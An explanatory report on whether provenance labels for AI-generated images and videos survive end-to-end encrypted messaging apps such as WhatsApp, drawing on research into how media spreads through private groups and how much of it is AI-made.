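# Provenance labels for AI-generated media in encrypted messaging apps

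## What are provenance labels, and what does end-to-end encryption change?

Provenance is information about where a media file came from, what made it and how it has been edited. Provenance labels carry that information to software or to people looking at the file. Cameras have long recorded the time and exposure settings in photographs, but interest in labels has grown with generative AI because people want to know whether a picture, video or recording came from a camera or microphone. Labelling is simplest on the open web, where a platform can examine every file users upload. In private chats on apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Messenger, the company that carries the messages cannot read them.

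Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a well-known politician pocketing an envelope of cash, and posts it on a public social network. A woman saves the picture to her phone and sends it to her family's WhatsApp group, where her brother opens it. The companies behind the generator, the social network and the messaging app each had a chance to tell him that the picture was AI-generated.

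### Ways to mark a picture

The generator can attach a manifest, a provenance record with a cryptographic signature. The main open standard for manifests comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition was formed in 2021 from two projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the coalition's steering committee now includes Google, OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Messenger.

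A manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, for example that an AI model created it. A claim ties the assertions together, and a signature covers the claim. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Every manifest must include a hard binding and an assertion listing the actions that produced the file. The hard binding is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from the file's bytes. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing one bit produces a different hash and so detaches the manifest from the picture. The standard allows later users of a file to delete some assertions, such as a location, but not the hard binding.

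To validate the picture, software checks the signature against a list of trusted signers, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. C2PA's public name for manifests is Content Credentials, and some sites show them behind a small "cr" pin. Under the coalition's current rules, the tool signs the manifest, so the record on the politician picture would name the image generator but not the person who typed the prompt. A publisher that wants its own name on a file adds a separate signed statement. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the Exif fields where phones store time and location, has no signature, and anybody can edit it.

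A watermark is a pattern embedded in the picture itself. An encoder makes slight changes to the pixels that people are unlikely to see, and a matching decoder can detect the pattern. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the pattern usually holds some provenance information, or at least an identifier that software can use to look it up. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive changes to the file that would break a hard binding, though designs differ in how much they tolerate. Google's Gemini adds both a manifest and a watermark called SynthID to the images it generates, and IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced the same combination. The drawback is that companies mostly restrict their decoders to themselves or trusted partners, since an attacker with a copy could use it to learn to remove or forge the mark.

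A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks, without adding anything to the picture. Because it depends on appearance, a resized copy gives the same code or a very similar one. The code can help trace a copy only if someone has already stored the original's fingerprint with a record of where the picture came from. Matches are approximate and can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way. Young and colleagues go further and consider fingerprints suitable for manual investigation but not for the high-confidence results that the public should see.

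Watermarks and fingerprints can also help recover a lost manifest. The C2PA coalition's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses the term soft binding for a watermark or fingerprint with this role. If the politician picture has lost its manifest, software can read the watermark, send the identifier to an online store of manifests and fetch a copy. To do this, the software has to contact a server that holds the manifest.

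Visible labels are the only marks people can see without software, and they come in two forms. A generator can draw a logo or the words "made with AI" into the image. That mark stays in the image until somebody crops it out or paints over it, and Young and colleagues warn that it is easy to remove and easy to forge. A platform can instead display a notice beside the picture. TikTok, for example, reads manifests on upload and adds an AI label when it finds one. The notice isn't part of the image file, so it is lost when someone saves the picture to their phone. The manifest may be lost too. LinkedIn shows the "cr" pin on signed images, but according to IPTC, the copy of the image it displays no longer contains the manifest.

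### What happens when she presses send

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt a message. The service that carries it does not have the key. By contrast, the phone company can usually see a photo attached to an ordinary text message, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, and Messenger began making it the default for one-to-one chats in December 2023. Some chats in these apps are not end-to-end encrypted, such as WhatsApp chats with businesses that use Meta's AI to answer customers, according to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*.

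The client, the app on each person's device, does all the encrypting and decrypting. When the woman sends the image, her client first prepares it, often by shrinking it and saving it again. The remaining steps follow the procedure for attachments in WhatsApp's white paper (2016). Her client creates random keys for this picture alone, encrypts the picture and adds a code that would reveal tampering. It uploads the encrypted file to a server, which cannot decrypt it. The client then sends the family group a small encrypted message containing the keys, a hash of the encrypted file and the file's address on the server. Her brother's client decrypts that message, downloads the file, checks that it matches the hash and decrypts the picture.

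| Where | Public post | Encrypted chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's device | Uploads the picture in a form that the platform can read | Prepares the picture, then encrypts it |
| Server | Can read a manifest, search for watermarks and add a notice, on upload or weeks later | Stores and delivers a file it cannot open |
| Recipient's device | Displays the picture along with the platform's notice | Decrypts and displays the picture, and is the only place where software can look for marks after delivery |

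### Encryption does not remove labels

Provenance labels survive encryption. Decryption restores exactly the bytes that were encrypted, so a manifest inside the file when the sender's client encrypts it is still there, and still valid, when the recipient's client decrypts it. The damage happens just before encryption, when the sender's client rewrites the picture. This creates a new file with different bytes, and the old manifest no longer matches it even if the app copies the manifest across.

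WhatsApp provides the clearest evidence that encryption and metadata removal are separate processes. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide for human rights investigators, explains that WhatsApp compresses a photo sent in the normal way and strips its metadata, whereas the same photo sent as a document keeps its metadata. WhatsApp encrypts both. Paul (2021) complained in a blog post that Signal altered his images on his own device, before encryption. Straight Arrow News' *Not so secret* reported concern that X's encrypted chat was leaving metadata in users' photos, whereas Signal removes that metadata by default. LinkedIn's missing manifests show that a service can also lose labels without encryption.

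The WhatsApp and Signal observations are five or six years old and concern Exif data and image quality, so they do not establish how today's apps treat manifests. They do show that stripping metadata is a design choice in the client. That choice is often defensible, because Exif data can include the coordinates where someone took a photo, and a person sending a picture from home may not want to reveal their address.

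End-to-end encryption prevents the server from seeing the picture. On the public network, if a picture has lost its manifest, the platform can still run a watermark detector, compare fingerprints, or add a notice after a fact-checker has examined the post. The server in the family's chat can do none of these. Meta's *The Labyrinth Encrypted Message Storage Protocol* (2026) acknowledges that many common product features become difficult when the server cannot see messages, except those that users choose to share with it. A draft definition of end-to-end encryption at the IETF, which develops Internet standards, also requires integrity as well as secrecy, so a service that wrote a label into the picture in transit would no longer be end-to-end encrypted.

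The clients at either end handle the picture in readable form, so encryption doesn't stop them from checking it for a manifest. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) describes how the company had to rebuild features that had relied on its servers so that they worked from device to device. A label reader would have to work the same way.

### Five conditions for a label to reach someone

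For the brother to learn from a label that an AI model made the picture, all of the following have to happen:

1. The generator marks the picture when it creates it.
2. The mark survives transport, which here means the public network, the woman's phone and the messaging app.
3. Something on the brother's device can read the mark.
4. The app shows him the result.
5. He notices the label and understands it.

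Call these events M, T, R, S and U. The probability that the label informs him is then

P(informed) = P(M) × P(T | M) × P(R | M, T) × P(S | M, T, R) × P(U | M, T, R, S)

where the bar means "given that". The second factor, for instance, is the share of marked pictures whose marks survive, and pictures that nobody marked do not enter into it. Since no factor can exceed one, the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If the app displays nothing, the fourth factor is zero and so is the total, however many generators sign their pictures. Perfect display would likewise achieve nothing for pictures whose marks the client had already removed.

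The factors differ between kinds of mark. Any software that implements the standard can read a manifest, but manifests break easily in transit. A watermark may survive, but the phone may have no decoder for it. A logo drawn into the picture doesn't need software to detect it or display a label, because the brother can see it himself. If a picture has several marks, only one needs to reach him. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, or remove them before posting, so the figure for deceptive pictures is likely to be lower than the figure for AI pictures in general.

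### What a label can establish

Suppose all five conditions hold, and the brother reads that an AI model made the picture. If the label rests on a valid manifest, he knows which tool signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. He can stop treating the picture as evidence of a bribe, though the label doesn't establish whether the politician ever took one.

The same gap exists with real photographs. The woman could send a genuine photo of the politician accepting an envelope at a charity event, with a valid manifest from the camera and the words "caught taking a bribe". The manifest covers the photo but not her message, so it would be valid even though the accusation is false. According to C2PA, validation checks whether a record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a trusted party, not whether it is true. Young and colleagues stress that how far to believe a record depends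 on who signed it. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. A trivial AI edit to an incriminating photo might be enough to get it labelled as AI, and viewers who saw only the label could dismiss the whole scene as invented.

On missing labels, the sources disagree. IPTC hopes that the absence of a manifest will one day be enough to signal that content may not deserve trust. The NSA guidance takes the opposite line: people leave provenance out for legitimate reasons, including privacy, and its absence should not automatically count against a file. For private chats the second view is the better one, and a little probability shows why. When the brother sees a picture with no label, his odds that it is AI-made should change by the ratio

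P(no label | AI-made) ÷ P(no label | camera-made)

If the messaging app strips manifests from every picture and shows no other label, every picture arrives unlabeled, so both probabilities are one and their ratio is one. He should be exactly as suspicious as he was before he looked. IPTC's hope would make sense only where genuine photographs usually arrive with their manifests intact and visible.

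## How do pictures and videos spread through private chats?

The politician picture was sent only once inside WhatsApp, by a woman to her family's group. Most pictures spread no further than that. A few pass through hundreds of groups, and some still circulate years after fact-checkers debunked them. The route matters for labels because an app or a person may remove a picture's mark each time it is shared.

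### How researchers see into encrypted chats

Researchers can get a group's messages without breaking the encryption. Every member's phone holds the decrypted messages, so researchers can join the group or ask a member for a copy.

WhatsApp groups are private by default, but anyone can join one if an administrator posts an invitation link on the web. Garimella and Tyson (2018), in *WhatsApp, Doc?*, found about 2,500 of these links through Google and specialist websites, picked 200 at random and joined the groups with a script. They collected 454,000 messages from 178 of the groups over six months in 2017 by reading the database on their own phone. Resende, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp*, did the same for Brazilian politics, adding the names of politicians and parties to their searches.

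Public groups are an unrepresentative sample of private messaging. In Garimella and Tyson's data, 85% of groups had members from more than ten countries, unlike a typical family chat, and the most active 1% of users sent 37% of the messages. The search terms researchers choose also largely determine which groups they find. Resende and colleagues could not judge how representative their groups were, because nobody outside WhatsApp knows how many groups exist.

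The alternative is data donation, in which WhatsApp users share messages from groups they select, and software removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) is the largest study to reconstruct cascades this way. Survey teams visited 100 villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and recruited 3,500 people, with quotas for age, caste and religion but not gender. Participants donated 5,158,879 messages from 5,953 groups, sent between October 2023 and June 2024.

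Donation gives researchers access to family, work and village groups, but people decide whether to take part and which groups to share, so someone in a group full of hate speech may well leave it out. The software used in these studies also skips groups of five people or fewer, and the data include no one-to-one conversations. If the woman's family group had only four members, neither method would have captured it.

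Fact-checkers can also learn what is spreading in private chats through tiplines, which are WhatsApp numbers where people can forward messages they doubt. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites earlier research that found much content reached tiplines before it appeared in large public groups. Tiplines are therefore good for early warning, but they only receive messages that someone already finds suspicious.

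### Pictures and video make up much of the traffic

In the Uttar Pradesh data, 41% of messages were images and 8% were videos. Resende and colleagues found a smaller share of images in Brazil's public political groups in 2018. Images made up about 10% of messages during a national truck drivers' strike and 14% during the election campaign, while videos made up 8% to 9%. The difference could come from the country, the year or the kind of group, but these two datasets aren't enough to tell which.

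Videos are more likely than images or texts to be forwarded many times. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, analysed 5.5 million donated messages from Uttar Pradesh during the 2024 general election. About 1% carried WhatsApp's forwarded-many-times label, which marks messages at least five forwards from the original sender. The figure was 10% for political videos, 1.4% for political images, 1.1% for political texts and 24% for videos of violence. An AI model sorted the messages into topics, so the percentages may not be exact, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between videos and other messages.

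*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) compared private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia and found that nearly half of the viral misinformation in each country was video. A labelling scheme that worked only for still images would miss a large part of this misinformation.

Sound recordings are less common, at 2% to 4% of messages in the Brazilian groups, but BBC journalists who went through the strike data found that people often used them to urge drivers to join the strike and stay in it. A generator also can't print "made with AI" on a recording, as it can on an image.

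### How far one item travels

WhatsApp keeps a rough record of distance. When someone forwards a message with the app's forward function, the forwarding score in the new copy goes up by one. Liu and colleagues tabulated the scores of 4.79 million messages:

| Forwarding score | Messages | Share | Groups where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not forwarded) | 3,629,277 | 75.8% | 5,953 |
| 1 | 803,607 | 16.8% | 4,295 |
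| 2 | 179,204 | 3.7% | 3,293 |
| 3 | 70,262 | 1.5% | 2,578 |
| 4 | 34,192 | 0.7% | 2,046 |
| 5 or more | 74,037 | 1.5% | 2,364 |

Messages with a score of five or more are rare, but 40% of the groups received at least one. So a person can see them regularly even if they are a very small share of all messages.

The score counts the forwards that led to one copy, but not how many other copies exist. To find that out, researchers need the whole cascade, the tree of groups that an item reaches. Liu and colleagues used fingerprints to recognise copies of the same picture or video even if they had been cropped or re-encoded. They knew when each copy arrived in a group, but not where it had come from.

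To fill in the routes, they took the first arrival of each item in each group and dropped any item that appeared in only one group. An algorithm then inferred the likely links from the timing. It treats the chance that group u passed an item to group v as proportional to

e^(−Δ/α)

where Δ is the time between the two arrivals and α sets how slowly the chance fades. If a video reaches one group at noon and another at five past, a direct link is plausible. After a gap of three weeks, it probably came by some other route.

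This produces only fragments, because most of the groups an item passed through were never in the sample. To estimate the complete cascade, Liu and colleagues assumed that it forms a regular tree. Each group passes the item to b other groups, which is the breadth, and the passing continues for h rounds, which is the depth. Here is a tree with a breadth of two and a depth of two:

- Start: one group has the video.
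- Round 1: it passes the video to two groups.
- Round 2: each of those passes it to two more, so four new groups receive it.

That makes seven groups. In general, the number of groups is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

The researchers assumed that they had a 2% chance of seeing any given group, and looked for the values of b and h that would leave fragments like the ones they had. The 2% is a rough guess. They had recruited about 1% of each village, and most participants had donated nearly 90% of their groups. They rounded up to 2% because a donor's group also contains many other villagers.

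A professional fact-checker also classified 2,019 items that already carried the forwarded-many-times label, identifying 401 as misinformation. The average estimates for each type were as follows ("unchecked" covers everything the fact-checker did not classify):

| Type of message | Breadth (b) | Depth (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 |
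| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 |
| Unchecked messages | 2.85 | 4.50 |

These small differences compound. Putting the averages into the formula gives about 770 groups for misinformation and 170 for unchecked messages. Most of that gap comes from breadth. Raising only the breadth, from 2.85 to 3.68, would increase the total from 170 to about 480, while changing only the depth would increase it to 250. Liu and colleagues combined their trees with the sizes of real groups and estimated that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as other viral messages.

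The comparisons are more reliable than the totals. When Liu and colleagues varied the assumption of 2% coverage, the harmful types still reached more groups than unchecked messages, but the estimated number of groups changed a lot. For misinformation, the formula gives about 1,600 groups with their estimates for 1% coverage and about 300 with those for 5%. In both cases, misinformation reaches between four and five times as many groups as unchecked messages.

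I would put little weight on the differences in depth.

The gap between misinformation and unchecked messages is about a third of a round. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated cascades with a true depth of about six, it overestimated the depth by 17% to 25%, and the real cascades seem to be shorter than that. The data also come from a single state. The fact-checker looked only at items that had already gone viral, so comparing misinformation with unchecked messages partly compares viral items with ordinary ones. Comparing misinformation with other viral messages is fairer, and it narrows the gap in breadth to 3.68 against 3.47.

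A typical message reaches fewer than 170 groups. The analysis included only items that appeared in at least two sampled groups, and with 2% coverage, such items have probably reached many more.

An earlier conference abstract, *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024), used donated data from 1,600 Indian groups and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that depth drives large cascades. It attributed this to WhatsApp's limits on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. Both results can be right, because the abstract measured breadth as the largest number of groups that received a message simultaneously, and depth as the largest number of times people had forwarded it.

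For labels, the shape of the tree matters more than its exact size. In a regular tree with a breadth of 3.68, about 73% of the groups are in the final round, at the end of the longest chains. Suppose the starting group has a marked copy, the cascade runs for five rounds, and the mark has a 90% chance of surviving each hop. Only about 62% of the groups would receive a marked copy. If the chance were 50%, the figure would be 5%. Real cascades are less regular, and many branches end early, but a mark still has to survive repeated handling to reach the people at the far end.

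### A fast start and a long tail

The best timing data come from *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and used fingerprints to track 784,000 distinct images for about eleven weeks around each country's election. They also simulated the effect of forwarding limits.

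Nearly 80% of the images appeared only once. The rest appeared in at least two groups, and 80% of those made their first and last appearances no more than two days apart. In India, more than half of the repeat posts of these images came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with about 20% in Brazil and Indonesia. Melo and colleagues checked the difference by hand and found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups, which partly explains the faster reposting there.

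Yet in Brazil and India, about 40% of shares came more than a day after an image first appeared, and 20% came after more than a week. Some images were circulating more than two months later. Most images can still be short-lived if the few that last collect a large share of the posts. Images probably circulate for longer than these figures suggest, because the researchers stopped watching after eleven weeks and could see only public groups.

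Garimella and colleagues found that misinformation can circulate for much longer in private groups. They collected 1,391 viral messages from 31 men in a village in the Indian state of Jharkhand, 74 Indonesian students and 75 Colombian research volunteers. Misinformation made up 26% of the viral messages in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. These samples are small and unrepresentative, and the percentages apply only to viral messages, not to everything people received. Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 misinformation items in India, 17 of 53 in Indonesia and 20 of 64 in Colombia, and had checked some of the claims again every year since 2016.

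Other members rarely corrected false claims. Garimella and colleagues found one correction in the Indian groups, one in the Indonesian groups and none in the Colombian groups. They suspect that published fact-checks don't reach the people who see the false claims.

A warning that depends on a fact-checker's verdict will miss much of the early spread, when copies may be minutes apart. A mark that a generator adds at creation has the advantage of being there from the first post. Marks that need a server are less reliable when media is still circulating years later. If someone opens a video three years after its creation and the manifest has gone, a watermark can recover the manifest only if the online store still holds a copy and the phone can still find a working decoder.

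### The same item enters more than once

Much of this material enters private chats from outside, often repeatedly, so a cascade with one starting point is a simplified model of how it spreads. Resende and colleagues ran the images from their Brazilian groups through Google's image search and found many of them on Twitter, Facebook and blogs. About 95% of the images that no fact-checker had flagged appeared on the web first. Images that fact-checkers had identified as misinformation spread both from the web to WhatsApp and from WhatsApp to the web, and WhatsApp was the primary source of 30% of them. The dates behind these figures are approximate because they depend on when Google indexed a page and when an image reached one of the monitored groups.

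Television is another source. Nemani and Garimella took 1,607 headlines from the YouTube channels of five Indian news anchors and searched for WhatsApp messages that covered the same stories and were sent within a week of each broadcast. They found 2,884 messages, 62% of which were images or videos. That fits their description of television reaching WhatsApp as screenshots and short clips, but matching messages by subject can't prove that a particular clip came from a particular programme.

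They also report that, on average, 28% of the messages on each story were viral, against about 1% of all messages. This probably overstates the difference, because their working dataset included every viral message but only a 5% sample of the others. About a fifth of the dataset was therefore viral before they searched it.

People alter pictures and videos before sharing them in private chats. In Colombia, Garimella and colleagues often saw clips of politicians or news programmes overlaid with satirical text. A rumour that escaped convicts were abducting children had circulated since 2016 and kept returning with photos of supposed criminals. Sometimes it appeared in altered forms in unconnected groups on the same day.

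Each re-uploaded copy also starts with a forwarding score of zero. In the Uttar Pradesh data, among items that had spread to several groups, those with a score of zero had an estimated breadth of 2.79, compared with 2.78 for those with a score of one. The zero-score copies had reached several groups without anyone using the forward function. One person may have posted the same file in each group, or different people may have saved it and uploaded it again, but the score doesn't show which.

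So the picture of the politician might enter WhatsApp a dozen times. One person might send the original file with its manifest, another a screenshot from the social network, and a third a clip of a television programme discussing it. A mark that survives only one of these routes doesn't help people who receive the picture by another. Fixing the forward function alone would also miss the copies people re-upload.

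### Telegram and other apps

Telegram is easier to study because its public channels are open to anyone and are not end-to-end encrypted. According to *TeleScope* (2025), a dataset of Telegram channels, a forwarded message retains information about its immediate source but not its full history. Researchers have to trace longer chains backwards from channel to channel. WhatsApp's score instead records how many times a message has been forwarded, but not which chats it passed through.

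In a Telegram channel, administrators do the forwarding, as *Identification of Opinion Leaders in a Telegram Network of Forwarded Messages* (2023) points out. An administrator who kept labels intact could therefore help a whole audience at once, whereas a WhatsApp cascade depends on many separate people. The 2023 study also distinguishes channels whose posts are widely forwarded from channels that mainly pass on other people's material. *Unraveling the Italian and English Telegram Conspiracy Spheres through Message Forwarding* (2024) traced forwards between channels and groups to find related communities, and concluded that forwarding signals shared interests as well as distributing content.

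These studies cover public broadcasting, though, so they reveal little about private conversations on Telegram. There seem to be no comparable measurements for Signal or Messenger. Most evidence on private chats so far comes from WhatsApp in India and Brazil, and habits may be quite different in countries where people use WhatsApp mainly to talk to family and friends.

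## How much of what circulates could carry a label at all?

An app that preserved every mark could still show labels only on material that somebody had marked. An AI label requires an AI tool that marks its output, and a camera's manifest requires a camera that signs its photos. Most pictures in private chats probably come from neither.

### AI images were rare in 2024

Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, estimated that AI tools made about 1.1% of the images in donated WhatsApp data from Uttar Pradesh. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's research site, the 3,547 participants donated about 2.1 million images from March to July 2024, a period that included India's general election. The researchers took a random 10% of the images and searched them in three stages:

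1. Gemma 3, an AI model from Google, picked out images that might be AI-made.
2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, checked Gemma's picks.
3. Human experts reviewed 3,158 flagged images.

This left 0.7% of the sample, or about 1,500 of 210,000 images (10% of 2.1 million). The experts seem to have rejected roughly half of what they reviewed.

Relying on software alone could have badly inflated the figure. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports a test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images, half of them AI-made. The model missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. False alarms inflate the count most when AI images are rare. If 110 of 10,000 images were AI-made, a detector with those error rates would find about 74 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

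Human review removes false alarms, but it can't bring back AI images that the first filter missed. To correct for these, Chauchard and Garimella estimated the filter's recall, which is the share of AI images it catches. They tested it on a separate set of known AI and real images, and they also audited images from the chats that it had discarded. The correction is then

true share ≈ detected share ÷ recall

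Raising the estimate from 0.7% to 1.1% to account for missed images implies a recall of about 64%, meaning that the detector caught about 64% of the AI images. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate is 0.9% to 1.8%. Recall ranged from 98% for Stable Diffusion XL to 49% for FLUX.1, and images from the most photorealistic generators were the hardest to detect. If every AI image in the chats had been as hard to detect as FLUX.1's, the estimate would be 1.4%.

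Chauchard and Garimella treat 1.1% as a lower bound. The correction accounts for AI images that the first filter missed, but not for those that GPT-4o or the experts wrongly rejected.

Most of the AI images were harmless. About 67% were greetings, devotional pictures, patriotic art and other images that people send to keep in touch, which the researchers call phatic. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, or about four in every 10,000 of all images, AI-generated or not. Misinformation was rare and consisted mainly of dubious health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure. AI images were also less likely than other images to carry the "forwarded many times" label.

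Chauchard and Garimella suggest that AI tools were still awkward to use, that ordinary editing was cheaper and more persuasive, and that people distrusted the glossy look of AI pictures. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, reports that people working to counter propaganda had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. It also reports that some Indian candidates had authorised AI portrayals of themselves. Garimella had earlier checked about 2,000 viral WhatsApp items from late 2023 by hand and found fewer than a dozen made with AI.

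The 1.1% figure covers only images. In the sample that Nemani and Garimella analysed from the same state and election, which included every viral message, 21% of messages were videos. The data are also more than two years old, and generators have since become better and easier to use.

### Fact-checkers are finding more AI

Counts from three fact-checking organisations rose sharply in 2025. The Indian figures come from *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) and from Alt News, which reports only the number of AI-made images and videos it checked. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) describes a study in which Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, counted its own fact-checks rather than surveying what Brazilians receive.

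| Fact-checker | AI-made, 2024 | Share of its checks | AI-made, 2025 | Share of its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM | 108 | 8.35% | 219 | 20.5% |
| Lupa | 39 | 4.6% | 159 | 25% |
| Alt News | 7 | not given | 39 | not given |

The shares make the growth in AI cases look steeper than the counts do. BOOM's percentages imply that it published about 1,290 fact-checks in 2024, compared with 1,067 in 2025. Its AI cases doubled, so their share of the smaller total rose to almost two and a half times its 2024 level. Lupa's total also seems to have fallen, from about 850 to about 640.

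The AI material that fact-checkers see is much less benign than the greetings in Uttar Pradesh. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 cases as "AI slop", low-quality filler such as fake scenes of animal attacks and of celebrities at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, including military leaders who appeared to make damaging admissions about the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Lupa found that more than three-quarters of its AI cases in 2025 exploited the face or voice of a well-known person.

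It would be a mistake to set 20.5% beside 1.1% and conclude that AI content had grown nineteenfold. Chauchard and Garimella divided by all the images in their sample, including family photos and good-morning cards. BOOM divided by the claims it chose to check, and fact-checkers choose claims that look false, important and possible to test. The two kinds of share are related by

odds of AI among fact-checks = odds of AI among messages × (chance of checking an AI item ÷ chance of checking any other item)

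Even if AI content had stayed at 1.1% of everything people sent, it could still make up 20.5% of what BOOM checked, provided BOOM was 23 times as likely to check an AI-made item as any other. (A 1.1% share corresponds to odds of about 0.011, and 20.5% to odds of about 0.26.) A difference that large is plausible, because nobody fact-checks ordinary personal photos.

The units differ too. A video that reaches 10,000 groups may lead to one fact-check, but it adds 10,000 messages to a count of traffic. Fact-checkers also cover public social media, where some of the growth may have happened. Lupa linked almost 90% of the misinformation it examined in 2024 to WhatsApp, but only 46% in 2025. It attributes the change to misinformation spreading over more platforms rather than to a decline on WhatsApp.

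AI content has probably become more common in private chats since 2024. All three fact-checkers report an increase, but we can't tell from their counts how large it is.

### Four kinds of misleading item

Whether provenance could help with a misleading picture or video depends on how someone made it. Four kinds cover most cases:

| Kind of item | Example | Marks that could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made, by a service that marks its output | Fake pictures of a political rally from a major company's image generator | The generator's manifest, watermark or visible label |
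| AI-made, by a tool that adds no marks | A fake photo from a downloaded model with no watermarking step | None from the generator |
| Edited by ordinary means | A clip of Delhi's chief minister, cropped to distort her position on voting machines | A manifest listing the edits, or a soft binding that leads back to the original's manifest |
| Genuine, with a false caption | A video of a dog attack in Thailand, shared as if it came from Delhi | A manifest from the camera or publisher that gives the date or place |

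BOOM supplied the last two examples. Well-known services produce material of the first kind. Anika K (2026), in *Fact-Check*, found that two images falsely linked to an opposition rally in Delhi were made with OpenAI's tools. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators with requests for fake election pictures and found real safety improvements at only one company. A label from the generator could warn people about such pictures if it reached them.

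Downloadable models are harder to cover because users run the software on their own computers and can skip the step that adds the mark. A fingerprint doesn't help with a picture that nobody has investigated yet. Detection software is also a weak substitute. Chauchard and Garimella's first filter missed about half the images made by FLUX.1, a downloadable model.

Provenance for ordinary edits has to start with the original. Suppose a news crew's camera signs a video and somebody trims it in an editing program that supports C2PA. The new manifest can record the trim and refer back to the original. If the program doesn't support C2PA, the viewer gets a broken manifest or none, and learns little about what changed. A soft binding might then recover the original's manifest, and the viewer could compare the trimmed video with the full one if the publisher had kept it online.

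An AI label doesn't help when a real photo has a false caption, because the photo isn't AI-generated. A signed date or location could expose the mistake, but only if the photographer had left those details in and the recipient looked at them. A notice with only the words "captured with a camera" would be accurate, but it might make the false caption more convincing.

Edited and miscaptioned items have made up much of the misinformation in Indian chats. In *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) studied public WhatsApp groups before India's 2019 election. They put known misinformation at around 13% of shared images in a preprint and around 10% in the published version. Most of it consisted of images out of context, photoshopped images and memes. During the 2024 election, most of the fake pictures and videos that fact-checkers saw online relied on simple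 editing or mislabelling, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Even in 2025, almost 80% of BOOM's fact-checks were not about AI-made content, although some of those were about fake letters and pamphlets.

Better statistics on the four kinds would be hard to collect. Nemani and Garimella recruited 40 local people to judge WhatsApp messages, and counted genuine media in a deceptive context as "misleading". At least three people judged each item, and they could see the surrounding conversation. For most categories of content, their agreement scored between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

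The fact-checkers' published totals also don't separate AI tools that mark their output from those that don't. To find out, a fact-checker has to upload an image by hand to each AI company's own checker, as IPTC noted in June 2026.

### How many generators mark their output?

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators. It found adequate machine-readable marking, such as watermarks or metadata, in 19 of them (38%), and adequate visible labelling for deepfakes in only four (8%). The paper points to conflicting incentives, because marking reduces the risks of AI content for society, but companies often want their customers to be able to make pictures with no sign of AI.

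The 19 generators that mark their output are 38% of the 50, but they could account for most AI images in circulation if they include the most popular services. Someone who wants to deceive can still choose one of the 31 that don't mark their output.

Reports differ on which companies have deployed invisible watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) names only Google, Meta and Amazon as having done so by September 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues also list Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.1, as adding them to some of their models. People can download some of the models on the longer list, so a watermark in the company's version doesn't guarantee one in every picture the model produces.

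These figures may be out of date because the law has changed. The EU now requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. *Watermarking* (2026) says that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. California's rules took effect in August. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that some companies committed to watermarking only after the new laws took effect.

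Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies, including makers of video avatars and synthetic audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator. These discouraging results don't show how much output is marked, because a detector can miss an image that was marked, and a company without a public detector may still mark everything.

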